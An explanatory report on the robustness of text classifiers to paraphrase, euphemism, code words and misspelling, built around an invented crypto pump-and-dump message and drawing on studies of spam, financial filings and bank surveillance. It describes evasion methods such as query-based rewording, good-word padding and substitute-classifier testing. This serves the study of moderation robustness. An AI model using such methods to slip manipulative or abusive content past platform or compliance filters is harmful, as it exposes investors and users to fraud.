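# How well text classifiers withstand paraphrase, euphemism and other disguised wording

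## What a text classifier does and what it takes to evade one

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe classification as assigning a category to an input. A text classifier is a program that does this for text. Often there are only two categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, abuse and ordinary talk, or market manipulation and ordinary discussion of markets. Large platforms run classifiers on what their users post. Some remove a post based on the classifier's output alone, while others use the output to choose which posts a human moderator should review.

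People whose posts keep getting removed have a reason to change the wording. An evader is a person or program that words a message so that the classifier misses it but the intended readers still understand it. Research on evasion began with spam filters in 2004, according to *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024), a study of attacks on misinformation classifiers.

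In a pump-and-dump, organisers talk up an asset they already hold and then sell it to the people who follow their advice. A promoter of a little-traded cryptocurrency token might write "Buy this token now, before the price triples" or, more discreetly, "Some portfolio rebalancing toward this token looks sensible today." Followers who know the promoter's habits will take the two messages as the same instruction. I invented these sentences, but *Hide-and-Shill* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives "portfolio rebalancing" in place of "buy" as an example of how manipulators in cryptocurrency markets hide a recommendation in neutral language.

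### From words to a verdict

A classifier first turns a message into features, numbers that represent properties of the text. It then combines the features into a single score. In the simplest design, each feature has a weight learned from labelled examples, and the score is the weighted sum of the features. Finally, the classifier compares the score with a threshold. Przybyła and colleagues write the rule as f(x) = 1 if and only if s(x) > t, where x is the text, s(x) its score, t the threshold and 1 the verdict "offending". The usual threshold is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the promoter's blunt message scores 0.83 and the neutral one 0.31, the classifier flags the first and passes the second.

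Commercial filters work the same way but use different scales. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested two spam-scoring services at the thresholds their vendors recommend. Spam Hunter scores messages from 0 to 10 and treats anything above 6 as spam, while OOPSpam scores them from 0 to 6 and uses a threshold of 3. A lower threshold catches more spam but also flags more ordinary messages. In the same tests, OOPSpam wrongly flagged only 0.53% of ordinary text messages but missed 68.75% of the spam. A third service, Plino, missed 16.58% of the spam and wrongly flagged 64.96% of the ordinary messages. Because these are different products, thresholds alone do not explain the gap between them.

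Classifiers also differ in their features, and three kinds matter for disguised wording. Keyword classifiers use a lexicon, a list of words or phrases that raise or lower the score when they appear. Sentiment classifiers use a number for how positive, neutral or negative a text sounds. Semantic models use a language model to represent words in context. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which should be close to the embeddings of texts with similar meaning.

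The promoter's blunt message contains a signal that each of the three families can detect: a telltale verb, an excited tone and a plain instruction. The neutral version keeps only the instruction, which is why many people expect semantic models to resist disguised wording better than the other two families. That expectation is reasonable, but it may not hold for every semantic model. These models learn from examples, and one trained mostly on blunt examples of manipulation may have come to depend on blunt words too.

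### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 messages, of which 100 are manipulative and 900 are innocent. It flags 80 of the manipulative messages and, by mistake, 45 of the innocent ones. Evaders then reword all 100 manipulative messages, while the classifier and the innocent messages stay the same. The figures in this table are all invented.

| | Before rewording | After rewording |
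|---|---|---|
| Offending messages flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Offending messages missed | 20 | 70 |
| Innocent messages flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Innocent messages passed | 855 | 855 |
| Precision | 64% | 40% |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Evasion rate | 20% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 88.5% |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offending, which was 80 of 125 before the rewording and 30 of 75 after it. Recall is the share of offending messages that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure, so it is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of innocent messages that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900. The evasion rate is the share of offending messages that it misses, or 100% minus recall.

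Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the most familiar of these measures but the least useful here. The rewording lowers it by only five points, even though the classifier goes from catching four in five offending texts to catching fewer than one in three. After the rewording, a program that flagged nothing would have higher accuracy, at 90%.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common offending messages are. Before any rewording, the classifier in the table has a precision of 64% when one message in ten is manipulation. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be 94% on a test set that is half manipulation. Salman and colleagues used an evenly split test set of 10,000 messages. In the Twitter data that Shi and colleagues collected, the manipulation label applied to 8.7% of discussion threads, and at that rate the table's classifier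 would have a precision of about 60%. Precision and F1 are therefore not directly comparable between studies with different proportions of manipulation, unlike recall and the false positive rate, which don't depend on that proportion.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack achieves its stated aim. It often differs from the evasion rate. Suppose that 52 of the 80 messages flagged at first get through after rewording, and that the classifier now catches 2 of the 20 it first missed. That leaves 30 flagged, as in the table. The evasion rate is 70 of 100, or 70%. The attack success rate, counted over the messages originally flagged, is 52 of 80, or 65%.

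*Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of attacks on models that choose among listed options, counts only the items that the model gets right before any change. This is the more careful practice, since a model that is already wrong cannot be pushed into error. Przybyła and colleagues apply a similar rule to what they call targeted attacks, which start from an offending text that the classifier has correctly flagged. In an untargeted attack, any change of verdict counts as a success, even if an innocent message becomes flagged, which doesn't help a promoter. *PivotAttack* (2026) describes its attack success rate only as the proportion of successfully misclassified examples, which could mean either 65% or 70% in the invented case.

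Any measure of evasion needs a baseline, because classifiers miss many messages that nobody has disguised for the test. Salman and colleagues note that papers on spam classifiers often report catching more than 99% of spam with fewer than 1% false positives. But when they sent unaltered messages to three filtering apps on real phones, the best app missed 8.01% of the spam and the worst missed 27.39%.

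### Getting past the classifier and still being understood

Evasion is hard because the message must pass the classifier and still be understood by its readers. Gibberish could meet only the first requirement. Przybyła and colleagues treat an attack as a balance between changing the classifier's verdict and keeping the new text similar to the old, and count it as a failure if it does not do both. Preserving the message can also mean keeping its contact details intact. In their spam experiments, Salman and colleagues did not allow their simulated evader to change web links, email addresses or phone numbers. A scam message with a broken link would earn the scammer nothing even if it reached the phone.

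Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn the balance into a formula. Let d be the amount of disguise, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the message, and D(d) the probability that the detector flags it. The evader's best choice is the d that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

An evader's success can be scored by multiplying the share of readers who understand the message by the chance that the detector misses it. In an invented example, plain wording that 95% of readers understand and the detector flags 90% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A moderate disguise, with 80% understanding and 40% detection, scores 0.48. A heavy disguise, with 20% understanding and 5% detection, scores 0.19. The evader does best with a moderate disguise, and Fillies and colleagues expect the best point to lie just short of where most readers lose the meaning.

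They tested the idea on 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, which they disguised in seven ways and at five strengths. The detector was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Getting half of the sentences past it took an average of 2.7 code words per sentence, compared with 4.4 paraphrased words. Altered spellings that produced non-words hardly helped, and the model still flagged over 80% of those sentences at the greatest strength. But the model had more trouble decoding code words than misspellings. It recovered the original word only 40% of the time when a sentence contained a single code word, while it could restore most of the misspelled words at every strength.

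So code words were better at evading detection but harder to understand. This result needs careful interpretation because the test used language models in place of human readers and counted a word as understood only if the model restored the original almost exactly. That standard suits misspellings but can underestimate how understandable a paraphrase is, since a person can follow the sentence without guessing the original word.

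Whether a disguised message is understood depends as much on its readers as on its wording. Fillies and colleagues point out that members of a community with shared references can understand more heavily disguised language. A pump-and-dump promoter can make only limited use of this, because the scheme needs outsiders to buy, and a phrase that only insiders understand reduces the number of potential buyers.

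### How much the evader knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines evasion as modifying inputs to a model already in use so that they still resemble the originals but the model makes the predictions the attacker wants. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. Grey-box attacks fall in between.

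An evader with no access to the classifier writes one disguised message without being able to test it. Trial and error is much more effective, particularly if the evader can see scores as well as verdicts. If a change lowers a message's score from 0.95 to 0.70 but the message is still flagged, only an evader who sees the score can tell that the change helped and continue in that direction.

Przybyła and colleagues recorded an attack on a propaganda classifier that had flagged a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" with 94.76% certainty. The attacking program tried 26 rewordings until it found that replacing "Despite" with "Given" was enough. The classifier then labelled the sentence free of propaganda with 54.65% certainty, which puts the propaganda score at about 0.45, just under the threshold. The researchers count this as a good-quality example because the change in meaning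 is small, although "despite" introduces an obstacle and "given" introduces a reason. A fair number of such shifts pass automatic similarity checks, so some attacks look more successful than they would be with real readers.

People do the same by hand. Kaushik and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* that players on the gaming platform reworded their filtered messages and tested the filter's limits.

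Researchers disagree about how much a test should let the evader know. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. Przybyła and colleagues consider both unrealistic for a social network's filter. They argue that platforms rarely publish their models, but that popular designs are so widely used that an evader can guess the general type. In their own tests, the evader has the scores, a general description of the classifier and its training data, and can make any number of attempts. This is generous, because a promoter on a live platform usually learns only whether the post stayed up, and can't try thousands of versions from one account without drawing attention. But an evader who gets hold of similar training data can build a substitute classifier and test against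 that as often as needed.

### What a reader needs to undo the disguise

When judging classifiers, it helps to sort disguised wording by what the reader must supply to understand it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to coded language on TikTok and Bluesky, sorting expressions into eleven classes by how the meaning is hidden and how a human recovers it, regardless of topic or motive. Three broader kinds are enough for comparing keyword, sentiment and semantic classifiers.

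Paraphrase and familiar euphemism require only ordinary skill in the language. A paraphrase rewords a message and keeps its meaning, while a euphemism replaces an explicit expression with a milder or more neutral one. The reader works out the intended meaning from context. Because the clues are in the language, a good semantic model could in principle use them too.

A code word depends on a shared convention. The word may be ordinary, and only people who have learned its hidden meaning know it. If a group agrees that "the weather in Lisbon" means a certain token, a person or machine outside the group cannot work that out from a single message, however good their general language skill. Ciphers also depend on a shared convention, since the reader must know the rule.

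A classifier only needs to tolerate odd spelling to catch surface disguise. The evader might swap a letter for a similar-looking digit or insert a space in a word. A human still recognises the word, but a program that looks for exact matches misses it.

The same phrase in the same sentence can be a different kind of disguise for different audiences. "Portfolio rebalancing" is a euphemism to a follower who infers from the context that the promoter wants people to buy. If the organisers have told a private group beforehand that the phrase means "buy at noon", it is a code word for that group. Evaders also combine methods, for instance by misspelling a code word. Of the 1,737 coded expressions that Firoozfar and colleagues found in the posts they studied, 257, or 14.8%, used more than one of their eleven mechanisms.

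## How keyword lists and sentiment scores work, and why neutral wording defeats them

The simplest way to catch "Buy this token now, before the price triples" is to list the words that give it away. A weighted lexicon turns such a list into a score:

s(x) = w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + … + wₖnₖ(x)

Here k is the number of entries in the list, nᵢ(x) is the number of times entry i occurs in the text x, and wᵢ is the weight of that entry. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is 0, the result is a plain keyword list, which flags any message that contains at least one entry.

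Suppose a lexicon for market manipulation gives "buy" a weight of 2, "triples" 1.5 and "now" 0.5, with a threshold of 3. The promoter's two messages would then score as follows.

| Message | Hits | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy this token now, before the price triples | buy, now, triples | 2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4 | Flagged |
| Some portfolio rebalancing toward this token looks sensible today | none | 0 | Passed |

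The messages share only the words "this" and "token", which also appear in ordinary posts about cryptocurrency. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a message with no hits gets the same score as a harmless message that also has none.

The owner of the list can add "portfolio rebalancing", which will catch this promoter for as long as the phrase stays in use but will also flag innocent posts. If 1,000 posts on a forum mention portfolio rebalancing and ten of them come from promoters, the new entry catches those ten and wrongly flags the other 990. When an evader chooses replacements that investors use every day, the list's owner must either miss the evader's messages or flag other people's as well.

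### Sentiment scores

Dictionary sentiment scores also count listed words, but the lists contain words with a positive or negative tone. If P(x) and N(x) are the numbers of positive and negative words in a text, and T(x) is its total number of words, a simple score is

sentiment(x) = 100 × (P(x) − N(x)) ÷ T(x).

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied company reports in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*. They used only the negative half of the score, 100 × N(x) ÷ T(x), because earlier research had found positive words less informative.

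With a positive list that includes "triples", the blunt message has one hit in eight words and scores 12.5. The neutral version has no hits in nine words and scores 0. A longer list might include "sensible", which would raise the neutral message's score to 11.1, but any nine-word post that calls a pension plan sensible would get the same increase.

Sentiment scores also have a weakness that keyword lists do not share, because an instruction to trade need not sound positive. "Buy this token at noon" is neutral in tone, but it contains a word that any keyword list for this purpose would include. "I love this community" scores high but contains no instruction. A manipulator who wants a price to fall will sound negative, if anything. So even when messages are not disguised, a sentiment score detects only enthusiastic promoters. The two methods can therefore fail on different messages, and Shi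 and colleagues include both a rule-based and a sentiment baseline in their cryptocurrency test.

A promoter who has a language model rephrase a post may lose the excited tone by accident. The news site DIGIT reports that researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rephrase 50,000 tweets and scored both versions with VADER, a dictionary-based sentiment scorer. Rephrasing mostly moved the scores toward neutral, whether the tweets had started out positive or negative.

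### Innocent words in spam

Spammers faced weighted word lists long before cryptocurrency promoters did. Many spam filters of the early 2000s learned their weights from labelled mail using a method called naive Bayes. The weight of a word in such a filter is

wᵢ = log [P(word i | spam) ÷ P(word i | legitimate mail)],

the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. A word found in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about 3.0, using natural logarithms. A word found in 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets about −2.3.

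Those negative weights let a spammer get past the filter in a second way, by leaving the telltale words in place and adding innocent ones until the total drops below the threshold. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), measured how many words this takes. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail by mistake, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling errors.

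Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already padded so much mail with them that they made a message look more like spam. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. The most effective method was to send test messages. The spammer changes a message one word at a time until the filter's verdict changes, which yields a message that is only just classified as spam. If adding a dictionary word to that message makes the filter accept it, the spammer knows the word helps. This method requires seeing the filter's verdicts but not its scores.

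The table shows how many added words got half of the previously blocked spam through, with the best word list of each kind.

| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Maximum entropy: test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public texts, without testing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
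| Thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail. But it gave some innocent words very large negative weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only nine of them to get spam past it. A filter's accuracy on undisguised messages was a poor guide to how well it would resist an attack.

After Lowd and Meek retrained both filters on data that included attacked messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, even with the innocent words still in place. They used the same word lists for retraining and retesting, however, so the result applies only to an attack that the filter's owner has already seen. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

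In a lexicon with learned weights, a euphemism can lower a message's score in two ways. Replacing "buy" with "portfolio rebalancing" removes a word with a positive weight and probably adds a phrase with a negative one, since innocent investors use the phrase more than promoters do. Padding a message with innocent words doesn't affect a plain keyword list, which has no negative weights. It does dilute a sentiment score, which is divided by the length of the text. Adding sixteen unlisted words to the promoter's blunt message would cut its score from 12.5 to 4.2.

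### Bad news without negative words

Investors use software to score the tone of company news, so companies also have a reason to manage their wording. Leippold's *Sentiment Spin* (2023) tested how far a language model could help them. Leippold used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate altered versions of negative sentences, meant to mislead sentiment classifiers. The originals came from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial sentences that human annotators had labelled for tone. The attack succeeded against dictionary methods for close to 99% of the negative sentences, while semantic models, such as those built on the language model BERT, "remain robust".

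An invented pair of sentences shows how a dictionary fails here. "Profit declined after a late restatement" contains three words from a standard list of negative financial words: "declined", "late" and "restatement". They make up half of the sentence, so its negative score is 50. "Profit came in below last year's figure after the company revised its earlier accounts" contains none of the three, but an investor would still take it as bad news. The 99% figure measures disguise only to the extent that GPT-3's versions kept their meaning equally well.

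The robustness of the semantic models needs a similar check, because a model that ignores changes in meaning will also look steady when someone rewords a sentence faithfully. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tested FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. One AI agent picked out 317 news sentences that named a company or other entity and gave figures, and a second agent altered them to reverse their financial meaning. FinBERT should have changed its label, but it kept the same one in 90.85% of cases. It failed most often on sentences it had first labelled positive, which suggests that it leaned on positive keywords. Yet Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used a stronger attack, rewording by GPT-4o, and misled both FinBERT and a similar model, FinGPT.

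### Company reports after the publication of a word list

Leippold was responding to a concern that companies already adapt their language to the software that reads it. The best evidence for this comes from Cao and colleagues' study of 324,607 annual and quarterly reports that US-listed companies filed between 2004 and 2016.

The study uses a change in the available word lists. For years, researchers had measured the tone of company reports with a general-purpose list from Harvard. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list made for financial documents. They found that almost three quarters of the negative words on the Harvard list, such as "liability", are not normally negative in finance. Their list became the leading one for software that scores financial text. If companies write with that software in mind, they should have started to avoid the Loughran-McDonald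 words after 2011, but they had no new reason to avoid the Harvard ones.

Some companies have more to gain from this than others. Cao and colleagues estimated how many machine readers a report could expect from the downloads of the company's earlier reports. They counted an internet address as a machine if it fetched the reports of more than 50 companies in one day. The heaviest machine downloaders included Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, two hedge funds that trade by algorithm. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

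negative share = β₁ × (D × Post) + β₂ × D + controls,

where D is the logarithm of expected machine downloads and Post is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for those before 2011. The controls include company size, profitability and the year, and some versions also allow for lasting differences between companies. The coefficient β₁ measures how much the link between machine readers and negative words changed after the list came out.

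For the Loughran-McDonald words, β₁ was −0.062 or −0.050, depending on the version of the regression. So when D was one standard deviation higher, meaning roughly six times as many machine downloads, the share of negative words fell by an extra 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points. That is about one word per 1,000, compared with an average of about 16. The paper's own estimate of the fall is about 5% of the average, or 0.15 standard deviations. The share of Harvard words did not fall, and in one version it rose slightly.

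The Harvard comparison matters because companies with good news would probably use fewer words from both lists. The timing is further evidence, because reports expected to have many machine readers and those expected to have few followed similar trends until 2011, then diverged. Loughran and McDonald had put a draft online in 2009, so some companies could have reacted early, but that would have made the 2011 divergence less sharp and would not explain it.

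A simpler comparison in the same study is less convincing. Cao and colleagues identify the words whose use fell most between 2004–2010 and 2012–2016, among those on the new list but not on Harvard's. These words include "restatement", "misstatement" and "restructuring", and the ten largest relative falls ranged from 10% to 35%. But the earlier period includes the financial crisis, when companies had more restructuring to report, so some of the decline may reflect a change in events instead of a change in wording.

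The 5% effect and GPT-3's 99% measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. Leippold's experiment measured how well a language model can alter single sentences to mislead a classifier. The filings show what companies did under a legal duty to be truthful, before such models existed. They don't show what replaced the missing words. A company that avoids "restatement" may describe the same event in milder terms or say less about it.

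### How banks monitor staff messages

Banks and brokers use lexicons to screen their own employees' messages. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, once required firms to review all correspondence about soliciting or executing securities trades, but it relaxed the rule in 1998 because email had made this impractical. *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) lets firms decide how much to review according to risk, although a supervisor must always review messages on some subjects. It advises firms to consider how to flag messages that may contain complaints, errors or "orders or other instructions for an account". A sentiment score would be of little use for that last category, which is close to the promoter's case.

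According to the law firm WilmerHale's (2007) summary of the draft guidance, firms should include industry jargon in their word lists, keep the lists confidential, and review and update them from time to time. Confidentiality is useful, since writers of company filings began to avoid the Loughran-McDonald words once they could look them up. But it offers limited protection. The spammers in Lowd and Meek's first scenario guessed well enough from public texts without ever seeing or testing the filter.

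Another law firm, McGuireWoods, reported that FINRA wanted firms to combine lexicons with random sampling because lexicons are not foolproof. A message's wording cannot affect whether it is randomly sampled, but if a firm samples 1% of its messages, a disguised one has a 99% chance of going unread.

Real surveillance rules are more elaborate than a list of single words. Behavox (2024), a company that sells AI monitoring to banks, described one in a submission to the US derivatives regulator. The rule looks for spoofing, which means misleading others about demand by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. It raises an alert when "spoof" or a related word appears within two words of a term such as "bids" or "market". It catches "Those are spoof bids" but misses "Those are fake bids", because "fake" is not on the list. It also misses "Those bids are just to spoof", which uses the same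 key words but in a sentence structure that places them too far apart.

Behavox also reports a test using 690 sentences, supplied by a client, that should have raised an alert, including some with slang, typos and varied wording. The client's old lexicon caught 15.45% of them and Behavox's AI model caught 86.94%, according to Behavox, which sells the model. Because every sentence in the test was offending, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show how many innocent messages either system would flag.

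False alarms are a large part of why banks want something better. Most of the cost of surveillance lies in having staff do the first review of alerts, according to 1LoD's *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026), an industry survey that a compliance software company co-sponsored. The trade publication A-Team Insight describes a firm that used a language model to cut its alerts by 98%, from about 900,000 to 16,000. The value of that cut depends on how many real offences were among the alerts it removed. Some respondents to the 1LoD survey doubted that vendors' AI tools work as well as the marketing suggests.

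Regulators have encouraged the experiments without prescribing a technology. Dominic Holland, director of market oversight at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, described a 2024 event where firms tested AI models for detecting market abuse. The aims included reducing false positives and detecting complex schemes better. But Holland (2025), in *Composing the future*, also said that AI amplifies existing risks around explainability, data quality and model validation, and that firms remain responsible for what their models do.

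1LoD describes the detection models of the past decade as still largely rule-based and finds that AI use often depends on the enthusiasm of individual employees. Several banks are still spending heavily to extend their lexicons and models to more languages.

### The case for lexicons

Lexicons have lasted partly because they are cheap to run. Searching for listed words takes little computing power, and a compliance officer can add an entry without labelled examples or retraining. But when FINRA consulted on its guidance in 2007, some commenters warned that small firms might not have the funds to buy lexicon-based review programs.

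The stronger argument for keyword lists is transparency. A reviewer can point to the entry that caused any alert. If the list misses a message, an auditor can confirm that no entry matched, add one, and rerun the list on old messages to count the extra alerts. Even Behavox, which calls lexicons inherently flawed, grants that they offer "clear transparency".

The company found its AI models' verdicts much harder to explain than a lexicon's scores. It tried methods that highlight the words with the most influence on a verdict, but found that they could mislead. "Fill me before the client" describes a trader putting personal gain ahead of a customer's order, while "Fill the client before me" describes proper conduct. The methods highlight "fill", "before" and "client" in both sentences. A lexicon built on those three words would wrongly give both sentences the same score, but an auditor could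 see exactly why.

Keyword lists still need auditing. Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder* reports FINRA's finding that millions of emails at Raymond James, a US brokerage, escaped meaningful review over a nine-year review period. FINRA also found that the firm's lexicon was not reasonably designed to detect certain kinds of misconduct that the firm should have expected, and that the firm did not periodically test how well the lexicon worked.

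Many firms can combine the two approaches. Global Relay's *State of AI in Surveillance Report 2025* (2025), from another vendor, describes systems in which keywords help to identify a risk and a language model then confirms it. This can remove many false alarms while keeping a record of which words raised the alert. But if only messages with a keyword hit go on to the model, the promoter's neutral message, which scores zero, never reaches the model.

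## How semantic models represent meaning, and why they are expected to resist rewording

A semantic model can respond to the promoter's neutral message even if none of its words is on a list, because every word in a text affects the numbers the model calculates. FinBERT, the financial sentiment model, is one example.

### From sentence to embedding

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. FinBERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. "Profit" is a single token, while a rare word such as "Österreichische" breaks into five.

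The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Language models learn these vectors from large amounts of text, typically by predicting missing or upcoming words. At this stage, the word "token" has the same vector in "buy this token" as in "a token of thanks".

Context changes that in the next step. The model passes the vectors through a series of layers, and in each one an operation called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector. In simplified form, the new vector for token i in a text of T tokens is

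hᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢTvT,

where vⱼ is the information that token j contributes and the weights αᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The model calculates the weights from the text itself, so "token" can take more from "buy" in one sentence and more from "thanks" in another. FinBERT has 12 layers, each with 12 separate sets of attention weights.

Pooling then reduces the many token vectors to one vector for the whole text, called its embedding, which in FinBERT has 768 numbers. Some models average the token vectors, while others use the vector of the last token or of a special marker at the start of the text. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared the first two methods in general-purpose language models and found that averaging was usually better at telling a paraphrase from a sentence that merely used the same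 words.

A final layer turns the embedding into a score:

s(x) = w₁e₁(x) + w₂e₂(x) + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈(x) + b

This is the same kind of weighted sum that a lexicon uses, but with the embedding's numbers e₁ to e₇₆₈ in place of word counts, plus a constant b. A classifier with two categories flags a text if the score is above zero. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary. FinBERT calculates three such sums, one each for positive, negative and neutral, and chooses the label with the highest sum.

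### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b lie is their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a model gave the promoter's blunt message (3, 4), the neutral version (4, 3) and an innocent post about the weather (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. The cosine similarity of the promoter's two messages is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, while that of the blunt message and the weather post is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. When two vectors a and b are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(a, b), so a similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28.

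### The argument for resistance

The case for semantic models rests on three premises:

1. Wordings with the same meaning appear in similar contexts.
2. A model that learns from contexts therefore places a paraphrase close to the original.
3. Texts that lie close together fall on the same side of the decision boundary.

If all three hold, rewording a text without changing its meaning doesn't change its classification. In the two-number example, a classifier might flag any text whose numbers add up to more than 5. The sum is 7 for both of the promoter's messages and 1 for the weather post, so the classifier would flag the neutral message even if no promotion in its training data contained the phrase "portfolio rebalancing".

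There is evidence that language models give paraphrases similar representations. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared the representations of paraphrases layer by layer. Their similarity was low in the early layers, where differences in words and word order still dominate, and rose as the network combined the words. Developers can strengthen this effect with contrastive training, which moves the representations of examples with the same meaning closer together and those of other examples further apart. *CALE* (2025) uses this method to give similar representations to different uses of the same concept, even when the words differ.

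### Opposites also share contexts

The link between meaning and context is called the distributional hypothesis. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), a study of Turkish synonyms, traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954. The weakness of the hypothesis is that words with different meanings can appear in the same contexts. "Hot" and "cold" fit many of the same sentences, as do "buy" and "sell" on a trading forum.

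*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity of word pairs in three language models and found that it did not reliably distinguish synonyms from opposites. A small classifier trained on the models' internal representations could often tell them apart, which shows that the models had encoded the distinction even though cosine similarity did not reveal it.

Euphemisms have the reverse problem, because they can share a meaning with a plain term without sharing its contexts. "Purchase" appears in much the same contexts as "buy", but "portfolio rebalancing" appears in articles about pensions and describes sales as well as purchases. A model therefore learns a meaning for it that differs from the promoter's, and has to infer the instruction to buy from the rest of the sentence. This makes the first premise much more reliable for an ordinary paraphrase than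 for a euphemism.

### Shared words and shared meaning

Embeddings can also lie close together because two sentences use the same words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" produced a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence produced 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found the same pattern in some embedding models, but others correctly placed negated sentences further away than harmless variants.

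Rizwan and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared most of the original's words but meant something else. One original described people near a table with open pizza boxes, and its distractor changed "open" to "closed". A model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Models trained for similarity were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name. They did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as open or closed, or a relation, such as inside or outside.

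The reason, according to *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), is that people reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's test sentences, shared words made up about 72% of the distinct words in a reversed pair, but only 6% in a fully paraphrased one. Frias also audited a working system designed to raise an alarm when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 such changes. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a similarity score of 0.9608, but the alarm would only sound below 0.60.

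Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. Given one of each, the two strongest of nine embedding set-ups scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The samples were small, at ten pairs per group, but the results suggest that good embeddings capture more than which words a text contains.

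In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) found less of this in a larger test of 900 sentence pairs that shared nearly all their words. By the same measure, most embedding models scored only 55% to 65%. But when language models with at least 1.5 billion parameters processed both sentences together, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers reached 90% to 96%. Comparing two texts directly is therefore much more reliable than encoding each one separately and measuring the distance. A filter that stores the embeddings of known scam messages and flags any message with a similar embedding uses the less reliable method.

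Deng's result has more to do with false alarms than with evasion, since an evader usually changes many words and keeps the meaning. But word overlap can also help the evader. Seven of the nine words in the promoter's neutral message also appear in the innocent message "Some portfolio rebalancing toward bonds looks sensible today", while only two appear in the blunt promotion. To the extent that shared words determine distance, the disguised message will be closer to innocent messages than to the one it paraphrases.

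A classifier may still work where cosine similarity gives poor results. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, found that closeness between sentence embeddings did not predict how well they performed on particular tasks. They conclude that linguistic information lies in weighted combinations of the embedding's numbers, which is what a classifier's final layer computes. Cosine similarity weights every number equally, but the final layer can learn to give little or no weight to those that mostly reflect the choice of words. Whether it does depends on its training examples.

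### Close together, on opposite sides

A paraphrase can lie close to the original and still fall on the other side of the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier in the two-number example flags a text when its second number is greater than its first. It flags the blunt message, at (3, 4), and passes the neutral one, at (4, 3), although their similarity is 0.96. To change the decision, a rewording must move the embedding further than its original distance from the boundary, known as the margin.

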